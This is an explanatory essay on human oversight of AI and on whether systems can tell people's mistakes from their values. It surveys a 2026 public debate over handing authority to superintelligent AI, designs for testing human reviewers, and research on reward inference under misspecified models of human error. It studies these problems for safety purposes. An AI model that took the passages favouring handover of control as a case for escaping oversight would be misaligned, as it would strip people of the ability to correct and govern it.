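Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to work towards "humanist" superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities but remains subordinate, controllable and in service of human interests. Suleyman also said that superintelligence should have limits. Making a system controllable does not ensure that people will notice when to stop it.

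A public argument broke out in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She describes a larger-scale version of the accuracy argument, in which refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also predicted "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control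 and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He would not let AI govern society, but he said more automation could save lives in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even there, he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without adequate supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

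Amodei's post did not satisfy all of his critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that it did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds more explicit statements from other Anthropic leaders. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who didn't want rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative. That fits what Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry share this expectation because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they agree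 it is good.

Anthropic's rivals have commercial reasons to stress the contrast, and in public the companies are not far apart. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". By the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*

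Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task resembles Coyne's between authority and evidence. If AI is better at choosing a drug dose, letting it choose takes no political power from anyone. But many tasks involve both kinds of question. Deciding who gets a scarce transplant requires forecasting who will survive and judging whose survival should count for more. A society could also automate one task after another, each for a good reason, until nobody understood enough to govern. People might keep every formal power to say no without knowing when to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

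### When oversight has worked

Oversight by fallible people has worked best where they knew something the machine didn't, as with the bird classifiers and the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. That experiment shows that people can help an AI that is more accurate than they are overall if they handle the cases where its confidence is low. There is little other evidence on dividing work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

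Jain and colleagues' raters did better with evidence alone than with the AI's verdict. An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore have reviewers look at the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Most of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied instead gave people the AI's answer and asked them to accept or change it.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, which is difficult when the AI rarely makes mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99% of the time and learn nothing. The organisation can plant cases with known mistakes among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. This would provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments. It would also measure how often reviewers fix wrong decisions and overturn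 right ones, which the organisation needs to know to judge whether the review helps. The planted cases have to look like ordinary work, because people may behave differently if they recognise them.

Green wants institutions to answer such questions before they adopt a system. Under his proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. This moves human judgement from thousands of hurried decisions to one that people can make slowly and with better information. It also makes the agency responsible instead of the official using the system. But an approval can go out of date as the system or its uses change, so someone still has to monitor the system and be able to reopen the decision.

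Planted cases can't test judgement on contested values, because there is no agreed answer to questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument. An outsider can still check whether the people who decided were representative of those affected, and whether the developer changed anything when those people said no.

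## Can errors be told apart from values?

Many raters prefer longer answers, but a developer can't tell from their votes alone whether length misleads them or they enjoy the extra detail. The developer should correct for the preference if it is a mistake, but give raters more detail if they enjoy it.

The definition of an underlying preference isn't enough to tell errors from values, because anyone applying it must already know which influences on a choice are biases. Chan and colleagues found that a system that knows the bias can infer preferences well, sometimes better than it could from rational behaviour. Inferring both the biases and the preferences from behaviour alone is much harder.

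### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They divide a person into a reward, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner, which turns the reward into action and contains all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy, a complete list of what they would do in every situation:

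policy = planner(reward)

An observer can see only the policy. If a diner always orders the fish and never the lamb, at least three pairs of planner and reward fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Value of fish | Value of lamb | What the diner orders | What a helpful assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Fish | Fish |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Fish | Lamb |
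| Indifferent: orders fish whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Fish | Either |

The proof requires only the indifferent planner, which would order fish under any reward. Every possible reward is therefore compatible with everything the diner does.

The standard choice rule for raters is ambiguous in the same way as the diner's choices. Under this rule, raters choose A 73% of the time whether beta is 1 and A is one point better than B, or beta is −1 (the rater is anti-rational) and A is one point worse. Developers avoid the second reading by assuming that beta is positive, which is sensible, but they can't confirm it from the votes.

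An assistant can't guarantee a small loss by playing safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if an assistant knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if an assistant must serve one of two dishes, each worth between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2 points, from serving a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 point on average in that case. One that favours either dish loses more on average when the other dish is the good one.

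### Why more data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation adds nothing. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, because the diner was certain to choose the fish under all three explanations. If the system starts by giving the rational diner a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, those probabilities will be the same after a million dinners.

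More data can resolve many other ambiguities. If someone walks towards a room containing both a coffee machine and a printer, an observer can learn which one they want by waiting until the two are in different rooms. This works only if the observer knows how the person plans, because otherwise the rival pairs of planner and values predict the same action in every building. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, still calls the general problem ill-posed because many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

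Scientific theories can also make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but an engineer could use either one to build the same satellite. With preferences, the choice of theory changes what a system does. A reply below the essay describes someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. One theory is that drinking coffee is a mistake and the person would rather not need it. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since people who try it tend to want more. Both can fit everything the person does, but a system that acted on the second would do terrible harm.

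### Why simple explanations do not settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

The argument is that no pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. Another empty explanation gives the person 1 point for following the policy and 0 for anything else. Each adds only a line or two to the policy, so both are close to the shortest explanation possible. And if some sensible pair describes the person correctly, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives a pair with the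 opposite values that is about as simple.

The two researchers also considered complexity measures that count a program's running time, but these leave the same problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the obvious empty explanations. But using one empty explanation in some situations and a different one in the rest could get around this rule.

They prove that the empty explanations are among the simplest, but only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. In support, they point out that a full account of someone's biases would include many details, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that after thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to separate values from mistakes.

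These arguments don't rule out using simplicity to find the sensible pair. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it may be one that pursues human goals in a biased way. Small differences between explanations that are "about as simple" could also matter. Under the usual simplicity rule, every extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, simplicity might favour it strongly. The case against simplicity is thus weaker than the case against data. But a developer who relied on simplicity would be depending on an unproven claim about human minds, and partly on the choice of programming language, which affects which explanation is shorter.

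### Predicting people is not enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thought even with these advantages, the problem was far from solved.

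Machine learning normally judges a model by how accurately it predicts, and a perfectly accurate model of a weak chess player plays weak chess. To play better on that person's behalf, a system must know which moves were blunders. A record of the moves doesn't mark the bad ones, and identifying them requires assuming that the player wants to win. This is why Christiano says the error model "isn't an afterthought". It determines which parts of the person's behaviour the system should keep and which it should improve on.

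Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thought such a model would work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Raters' work includes tasks close to the driving case, such as checking a summary for a wrong date, and tasks closer to setting policy, such as judging how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

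### A bias that leaves no trace

The planner-reward theorem allows for people who choose in very strange ways, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ambiguity with a more ordinary flaw, a user who misjudges results. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, such as two search tools. After each try, the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks each tool with a probability equal to the chance they now give it of being the best. An AI system sees the choices, but not whether a search succeeded or what the user thought of it.

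Let u be the chance that the user recognises a success and v the chance that the user takes a failure for a success. Then

perceived success rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the tools really succeed 80% and 40% of the time, with u at 0.9 and v at 0.3.

| Tool | True rate | Calculation | Perceived rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.54 |

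A second, unbiased user has tools that really succeed 78% and 54% of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to pick the first tool on the first try. Whichever tool they pick, they are equally likely to think it worked, so their beliefs change in the same way, and the same holds for every later try. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method that uses only the users' choices can distinguish them better than a coin toss, however many choices it has. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices were 50% accurate. A system that also had the real results could distinguish the users.

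In this example, the bias shrinks the gap between the tools from 40 points to 24, but the better tool still looks better, as it always will when u is larger than v. A system that only has to recommend one of the tools would therefore choose correctly. But if u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the better tool seems to succeed 40% of the time and the worse one 60%. The user then comes to favour the worse tool, and the system can't distinguish this from a well-founded preference.

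### Exposing a bias with staged failures

Confirmation bias is a different kind of distortion because it depends on what the user already believes. The biased users in the model always notice a success, but become less likely to notice a failure as they grow more confident. In one simulation, a user who expected a 50% success rate noticed 25% of failures, while a user who expected 90% noticed only 1%. Of 4,000 such users who started out leaning towards an option that worked half the time, 1,824 became locked into it, although another option worked 80% of the time.

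A system can expose this bias by deliberately making the user's favourite tool fail. Suppose a user's beliefs are equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect the tool to work 83% of the time. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased user has a tally of 5 successes and 17 failures, expects a success rate of 23%, and will usually try something else. A user so biased that they saw every failure as a success has a tally of 21 successes and 1 failure, expects a success rate of 95%, and keeps using the tool.

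Biechy and colleagues simulated two versions of the test. They ran each version until it could identify the user's type about 95% of the time, assuming both types are equally common.

| Version | Rounds needed | Average staged failures for an unbiased user |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes the user keep using the tool | 16 | 16.1 |
| The tool fails only when the user chooses it | 27 | 9.6 |

The biased users in this comparison were extreme. At the start of the test, they would have noticed fewer than one failure in 3,000. The test also worked on considerably weaker biases, but 600 rounds were not enough for some of the weakest. The theorem behind the test guarantees success only after 260 rounds in this setting, so the simulations did far better than the worst case.

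The test can fail completely when the distortion is fixed. If v is 0, the user misses some successes but recognises every failure. A staged failure then looks the same to this user as to the unbiased user in the matching world, so the system learns nothing from it. With v at 0.3, as in the search example, the biased user would mistake 30% of staged failures for successes, while the unbiased user would mistake none. The two should behave differently, but the researchers have not worked out how well a system could exploit this. They also don't know whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

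Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would drive many users away. They would ban fabricated outcomes altogether, and want tests to use consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. The test could also misjudge people, such as someone who knows a tool well and keeps using it because they have good reason to think the fault is temporary. Since all the users were simulated, nobody yet knows how often this would happen.

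### Assumptions that people already share

The planner-reward theorem shows that no method can learn people's values without making assumptions about people. It does not show how much a system has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a system given a few assumptions could learn the rest from data. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that favour one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same behaviour. One such assumption is that people are not anti-rational. It rules out the worst misreading of the diner, but it does not determine whether a rater's liking for long answers is a bias.

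People seem to solve this problem every day. *Is my result wrong?* describes someone who watches another person, guesses what that person wants, and hears that the guess was right. Armstrong argues that people can do this because evolution has given them similar mental machinery for understanding one another, so they interpret the same behaviour in similar ways. If so, people agree because they share assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour. These shared assumptions would also explain why the human onlookers in the study by Evans and colleagues mostly understood Alice's detour into the donut store.

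This reply leaves the theorem intact but makes the practical problem look easier, because a system could copy the assumptions that people share. A companion to an earlier essay, *Normative assumptions*, looks for some of these in the anchoring bias, in which people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. Almost everyone calls this a mistake. The essay treats offering more as perfectly rational if the seller complimented the buyer in front of a large audience, and as something in between if the compliment was private. People offer more in all three cases, but they have strong views about which influences ought to matter, and a system would have to learn those views as well as the behaviour.

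People don't all make the same assumptions about why someone acted or whether the action was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same actions. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Copying human assumptions will therefore work best for errors that nearly everyone recognises, such as picking up the wrong mug. For disputed cases, somebody has to decide whose assumptions the system will use.

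### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could also let a system learn how people plan instead of writing the biases in by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving through small mazes. Some were rational, some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were over- or underconfident. Half of the kinds also made random errors.

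The researchers trained a neural network, the planner, to reproduce people's moves. Because of the planner-reward theorem, they needed further assumptions, which differed between their two methods. Both methods assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. One also assumed that the person's rewards were known in some of these mazes, and learned the planner from 7,000 of them. The other also assumed that people are close to rational. It started with a network that imitated a rational planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

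The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a system would collect if it acted on the rewards it had inferred.

| What the system assumed or learned about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed the standard choice rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned both together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
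| Learned both together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. Without the assumption that people are nearly rational, the system had no basis for deciding whether someone was seeking a reward or avoiding its opposite. Yet this version was the best at predicting what a rational person would do when the walls moved, with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. This closely fits Christiano's warning, because the best predictor had learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted.

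Shah and colleagues were cautious about their successes. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planning algorithm, a system watching a rational person collected 98.1% of the reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards collected about 87%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the biases gained. But the exact algorithm assumed that the person was rational, which was true in that comparison. Across all 12 kinds of people, it averaged 71.9%, and it fell to 8.7% for people whose only flaw was random error. Learning the planner therefore did better overall in these mazes, although a better fixed assumption about random error might have closed much of the gap.

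The assumptions raise bigger doubts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, because they rely on different rules of thumb. Somebody also has to supply the known rewards. This is easy in a game with a score, where everyone agrees on the player's goal. For moral or political questions, a developer who could list the right rewards would already have solved much of the problem. And a system that assumes people are nearly rational may still be misled by a bias that affects most of someone's choices, or by even small mistakes in its error model.

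### Watching people learn

People often get better at choosing with experience, so their later choices may reveal more about their preferences than their early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best.

The first case is a person who is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total value lost by not choosing the best option every time, and for a no-regret learner the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A system can then find the best option by simply guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. If option values lie between 0 and 1, the system loses at most 1 point more in total than the person does.

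The system can't, in general, learn how much better the best option is than the others. Suppose a viewer picks a thriller every time. Thrillers may be worth 1 and everything else 0, or all films may be equally good. The viewer loses nothing by picking thrillers in either case, so both are consistent with a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no algorithm can resolve this ambiguity. It matters once thrillers are unavailable or expensive, because the system can't determine whether a comedy would be almost as good or worth nothing to the viewer.

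The system can recover the sizes if the viewer follows the standard choice rule while learning, because an occasional choice of comedy is then as informative as a minority vote in RLHF. The system also has to know beta, and the viewer's own estimates have to approach the truth over time.

Both results assume that errors fade, so they help with inexperience but not with lasting biases. The daily smoker in Evans and colleagues' example may have had years to learn, but a system that assumes a no-regret learner must still infer that smoking is their best option. The users in Biechy and colleagues' confirmation trap also break the assumption, because they keep losing value for as long as they stay in the trap. A system that relied on their latest choice would favour the wrong tool.

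### What people say about their own mistakes

The smoker may also say that they want to quit. This helps a system tell errors from values only if the system assumes something about when to believe what people say. Speech is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes everything a person would say, and the system could read the remark as sincere or as an attempt to please a doctor.

Armstrong's essay on regret, *Normative assumptions*, gives the example of a person who randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the phone. They may want the sword, or they may want the phone and enjoy lying about it. If an AI system assumes that expressions of regret are sincere, it can rule out the second explanation. It still can't rule out that the person wants the sword, tries to hide this, and fails every time.

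If the person also consistently goes out of their way to get swords, the simplest explanation still consistent with the added assumption is that they want swords and act sensibly. But people don't always express regret sincerely. Someone who thanks a beloved but formal relative for an iPhone may be hiding their disappointment, so the system needs to know when the assumption applies. It could ask people which expressions of regret are genuine, but their answers would have biases too. Using different people to check the answers replaces one group's biases with another's.

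A system might instead look at how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's play. Brain data might show the same for a person, but only if researchers knew which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

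To check a preference for long answers, a developer can show raters a long answer and a short one with the same content, point out the repetition, and ask them to choose again. If most switch to the short answer, the developer has good reason to treat the original preference as an error. If they still want the long one, the preference is probably a matter of taste. This test assumes that a choice made with better information should count for more than the first one. Most people would accept that assumption, but the developer has to make it, because votes alone can't establish it.

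## How accurate must the model of human error be?

A developer who decides that raters' preference for long answers is a mistake still has to estimate how strong that preference is, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. Raters also have habits that no error model includes. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the conclusions about what people want, improving the model will steadily improve those conclusions. But if small errors can cause large ones, the whole approach is unreliable, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person.

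Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that both can happen.

### A rare quirk that misleads the system

In the example of the bad outcome, a person can choose any setting between 0 and 1. People differ in which end they prefer, and the system assumes that they follow the standard choice rule. The real person prefers the low end and follows the rule for almost all settings, but wildly overvalues a tiny range at the very top.

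Suppose the sliver is a trillionth of the slider wide, and the person is a billion times more drawn to it than the rule predicts. About one in 1,700 of their choices will land in it, so the rule describes their choices very well. But if the only choice the system sees falls in the sliver, the system will infer that the person likes the high end, which is as wrong as it could be.

The general theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model of human error and any set of observed choices. For any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that limit, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

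Hong and colleagues don't think this is likely in practice, because in the proof the quirk affects exactly the actions the system happened to observe. Over thousands of choices, the person with the slider would mostly pick low settings, and the system would detect this.

### When the damage stays in proportion

Ordinary lapses of attention do much less harm. For example, a rater might follow the choice rule with beta at 1 but sometimes answer at random, while the system's error model doesn't account for the random answers.

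| Answers given at random | Inferred gap when the true gap is 1 | Inferred gap when the true gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 4.08 |
| 4% | 0.95 | 3.61 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 2.82 |

The system always ranks the better output higher. For the smaller gap, doubling the rate of random answers roughly doubles the error in the estimate. For the larger gap, a rate of just 2% shrinks the estimate by almost a fifth. This is because the system assigns a very low probability to wrong answers when one output is much better, so each wrong answer counts as strong evidence of a smaller gap.

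Hong and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to changes in reward. For the choice rule, 2/c is about 10 if reward gaps never exceed 1 point, and about 300 if they can reach 5.

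The limit holds only if choices respond to reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to pick vanilla again. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that sensible behaviour can break this condition. In a small maze, going up is the best move when one reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The formal condition is also stricter than the chocolate example suggests. The rater who answers at random 2% of the time fails it once gaps exceed about 2.3 points.

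The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In simulated mazes, people either underestimated how often their steps would go astray or cared too little about the future, and the system's model of them included neither flaw. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity, so they tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the landing pad was. As the researchers mixed more of the real players' behaviour into its model of them, its estimate steadily improved.

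This was an easy test, because the system had to infer only one number and its model moved straight towards the truth. In practice, researchers add one bias at a time, which can make a model worse. Suppose raters overrate long answers by half a point and underrate technical answers by half a point, so they score long technical answers correctly. A system that corrects only for length will score those answers half a point too low, although its error model is more detailed than one with no corrections.

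### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In tasks with several steps, such as the maze and the lander, the system also has to assume how much the person cares about later rewards (the discount rate). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that the system generally has to get this rate exactly right to guarantee that it learns what the person would most want to do. Two years later, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct rate might not give nearly correct results, as they had expected it would.

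Suppose someone can walk straight home, which is worth 0.5 to them, or go via a bakery. The bakery route has two steps, each with its own reward. The system assumes that this person discounts a reward one step later to 0.90 of its value, but they discount it to 0.91.

| Rewards for the two steps | Value of the route at 0.90 | Value of the route at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 91, then −100 | 91 − 90 = 1 | 91 − 91 = 0 |

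The person's real rewards are in the top row, so they go to the bakery. At a discount rate of 0.90, both rows give the route the same value, so the system can't tell the rows apart however long it watches. If it chooses the bottom row and later learns the person's true discount rate, it will advise them to go straight home. Even if the true rate were 0.901, rewards of 901 and −1,000 would cause the same mistake, so no error in the rate is small enough to be safe.

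Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for almost any environment and all the standard models of behaviour. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the model's discount rate is wrong at all, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be at least 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated rewards.

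They proved the same for errors about how the world works. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right might slide straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal chances. One possible reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. A second takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 for either diagonal. Trying to step right earns 1 point on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, it earns 1 point under the first and loses 1 under the second. A system that is wrong about which floor the person was on may therefore learn the opposite of what the person wants.

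These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who derived a limit on the damage from a wrong discount rate. But they assumed that only one reward fits the data, which rules out the bakery problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is rarely true. They also object that, under Hong and colleagues' measure of reward error, doubling every reward is a large error even though it changes no decision.

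The limit is also too loose to be very useful. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula allows a model error of up to 4.4. Even if c is 1, the limit on the squared reward error is then 8.9, but the squared difference between two rewards in that range can't exceed 4. The optimistic case therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

The pessimistic theorems describe the worst case. A system that preferred small rewards would pick 1 and 0 over 91 and −100. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the developer then has to be sure that the person's real reward is not among those ruled out. The bakery problem also matters less for raters who compare two short chatbot answers than for people who demonstrate a task to a robot or judge an AI agent's long series of actions, because the raters don't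 plan several steps ahead.

### A wrong beta

Assuming the wrong beta does little harm if people follow the choice rule. Skalse and Abate proved that the system will still rank everything in the right order. If the real beta is 2 and the system assumes 1, it will infer gaps in value between options that are twice as large as the real ones. In RLHF, a developer can compensate by doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

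The proof requires beta to be the same for all of a person's choices. Suppose output A is 1 point better than B, and output C is 2 points better than B. Raters compare A with B carefully, at a beta of 1, and 73% choose A. C is about an unfamiliar subject, so they compare it with B at a beta of 0.25, and 62% choose C. A system that assumes a beta of 1 for both comparisons will put C only half a point above B, and so wrongly rank A above C.

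Skalse and Abate also proved a weaker guarantee that covers many other errors. If people choose each option some of the time but choose the best one most often, a system using the standard rule will still learn which option is best. The system can get this wrong when most people pick the worse option, as they do in the Linda problem.

### Lowering beta for suspect rankings

Horter and colleagues address both problems by giving each ranking its own beta. An AI judge sees the question, the two answers and the one the rater chose, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

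beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (theta − D)))

where theta is the value of D at which beta falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. With k at 10 and theta at 0.5, a ranking with D at 0.2 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with D at 0.8 gets 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the sound answer. If every rater has a beta of 1, the best-fitting reward is 1.1 points higher for the biased answer than for the sound one. If the three biased choices get a beta of 0.05 and the sound one gets 0.95, the reward is about 2.5 points higher for the sound answer.

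The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions on 8 biases, and the part of CogBias they used has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. They reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one biased. They then created the rankings themselves, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these rankings, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested that model on new questions.

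| Test | Biased rankings per sound one | Untrained model | Trained with beta at 1 | Trained with variable beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 1 | 42.4% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| CogBias | 3 | 42.4% | about 1.7% | 67.6% |
| CogBias | 5 | 42.4% | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| BRU | 3 | about 41% | about 10% | 49.2% |

The percentages are the share of sound answers. With variable beta, the model learned to avoid biases even though most rankings in its training data were biased. On BRU, its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance, since the test had only 21 questions. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Training on CogBias made no significant difference to the first model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The model trained on BRU also scored higher than the untrained one on CogBias questions about anchoring (44.3% against 37.7%).

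The comparison with a fixed beta shows that the judge's scores contain useful information, but not that adjusting beta is the best way to use it. A positive beta that is the same for every ranking never changes which answer is ahead, so Horter and colleagues did no better with fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 than with 1.

The same reasoning explains why the BRU score fell to 9.4% when they based beta only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen. All four rankings of a question then had the same beta, so the biased majority won again. Scoring the choice itself lets the system keep the answer of a rater who avoided the bias.

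### How good the judge has to be

The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Across the 29 biases in CogBias, the correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement over a fixed beta was 0.84. The share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, and by at most 1 point for the 4 on which it was less than 55% accurate.

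The average of 67.6% therefore combines biases that the method nearly eliminated with four that it hardly affected. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make the bias worse, but they compared the result with a model that had already learned to give biased answers almost every time. For those four biases, a developer would probably have done better not to train on the rankings at all.

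They also tested the effect of noise in the judge's scores. They added random errors until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, then recalculated the betas. They measured the gap between the betas for sound and biased choices, and divided the gap when the judge was right by the gap when it was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Because it stayed above 1, they concluded that the method is relatively insensitive to the judge's mistakes.

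That conclusion goes too far, because no models were retrained with the noisy scores. A ratio above 1 also doesn't guarantee that the sound answer gets the higher reward. If there are three biased rankings and one sound one, the sound ranking needs a beta more than three times as high as each of the others to outweigh them. Suppose k is 10, theta is 0.5, and the judge gives the biased choices a D of 0.55 and the sound one 0.45. The betas are then 0.38 and 0.62. The judge is right, but the sound ranking's beta is less than twice as high, so the biased answer still gets the higher reward. The drop in performance on the biases that the judge couldn't recognise is better evidence of how much its accuracy matters.

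### Discounting compared with deleting

In the CogBias experiment, k was 30 and theta was 0.40, so beta fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rose from 0.3 to 0.5. For BRU, k was 100, and beta fell by the same amount as D rose by only 0.06. At these settings, beta works almost like a switch that keeps some rankings and ignores the rest.

The paper doesn't test whether deleting the flagged rankings would have worked just as well. It compares its method only with fixed betas, random betas and variations on the formula. It also doesn't test training on the judge's own choices, as in AI feedback. Since the data contained rankings in both directions for every question, the judge's scores largely determined which answer won, and the simulated raters may have contributed very little.

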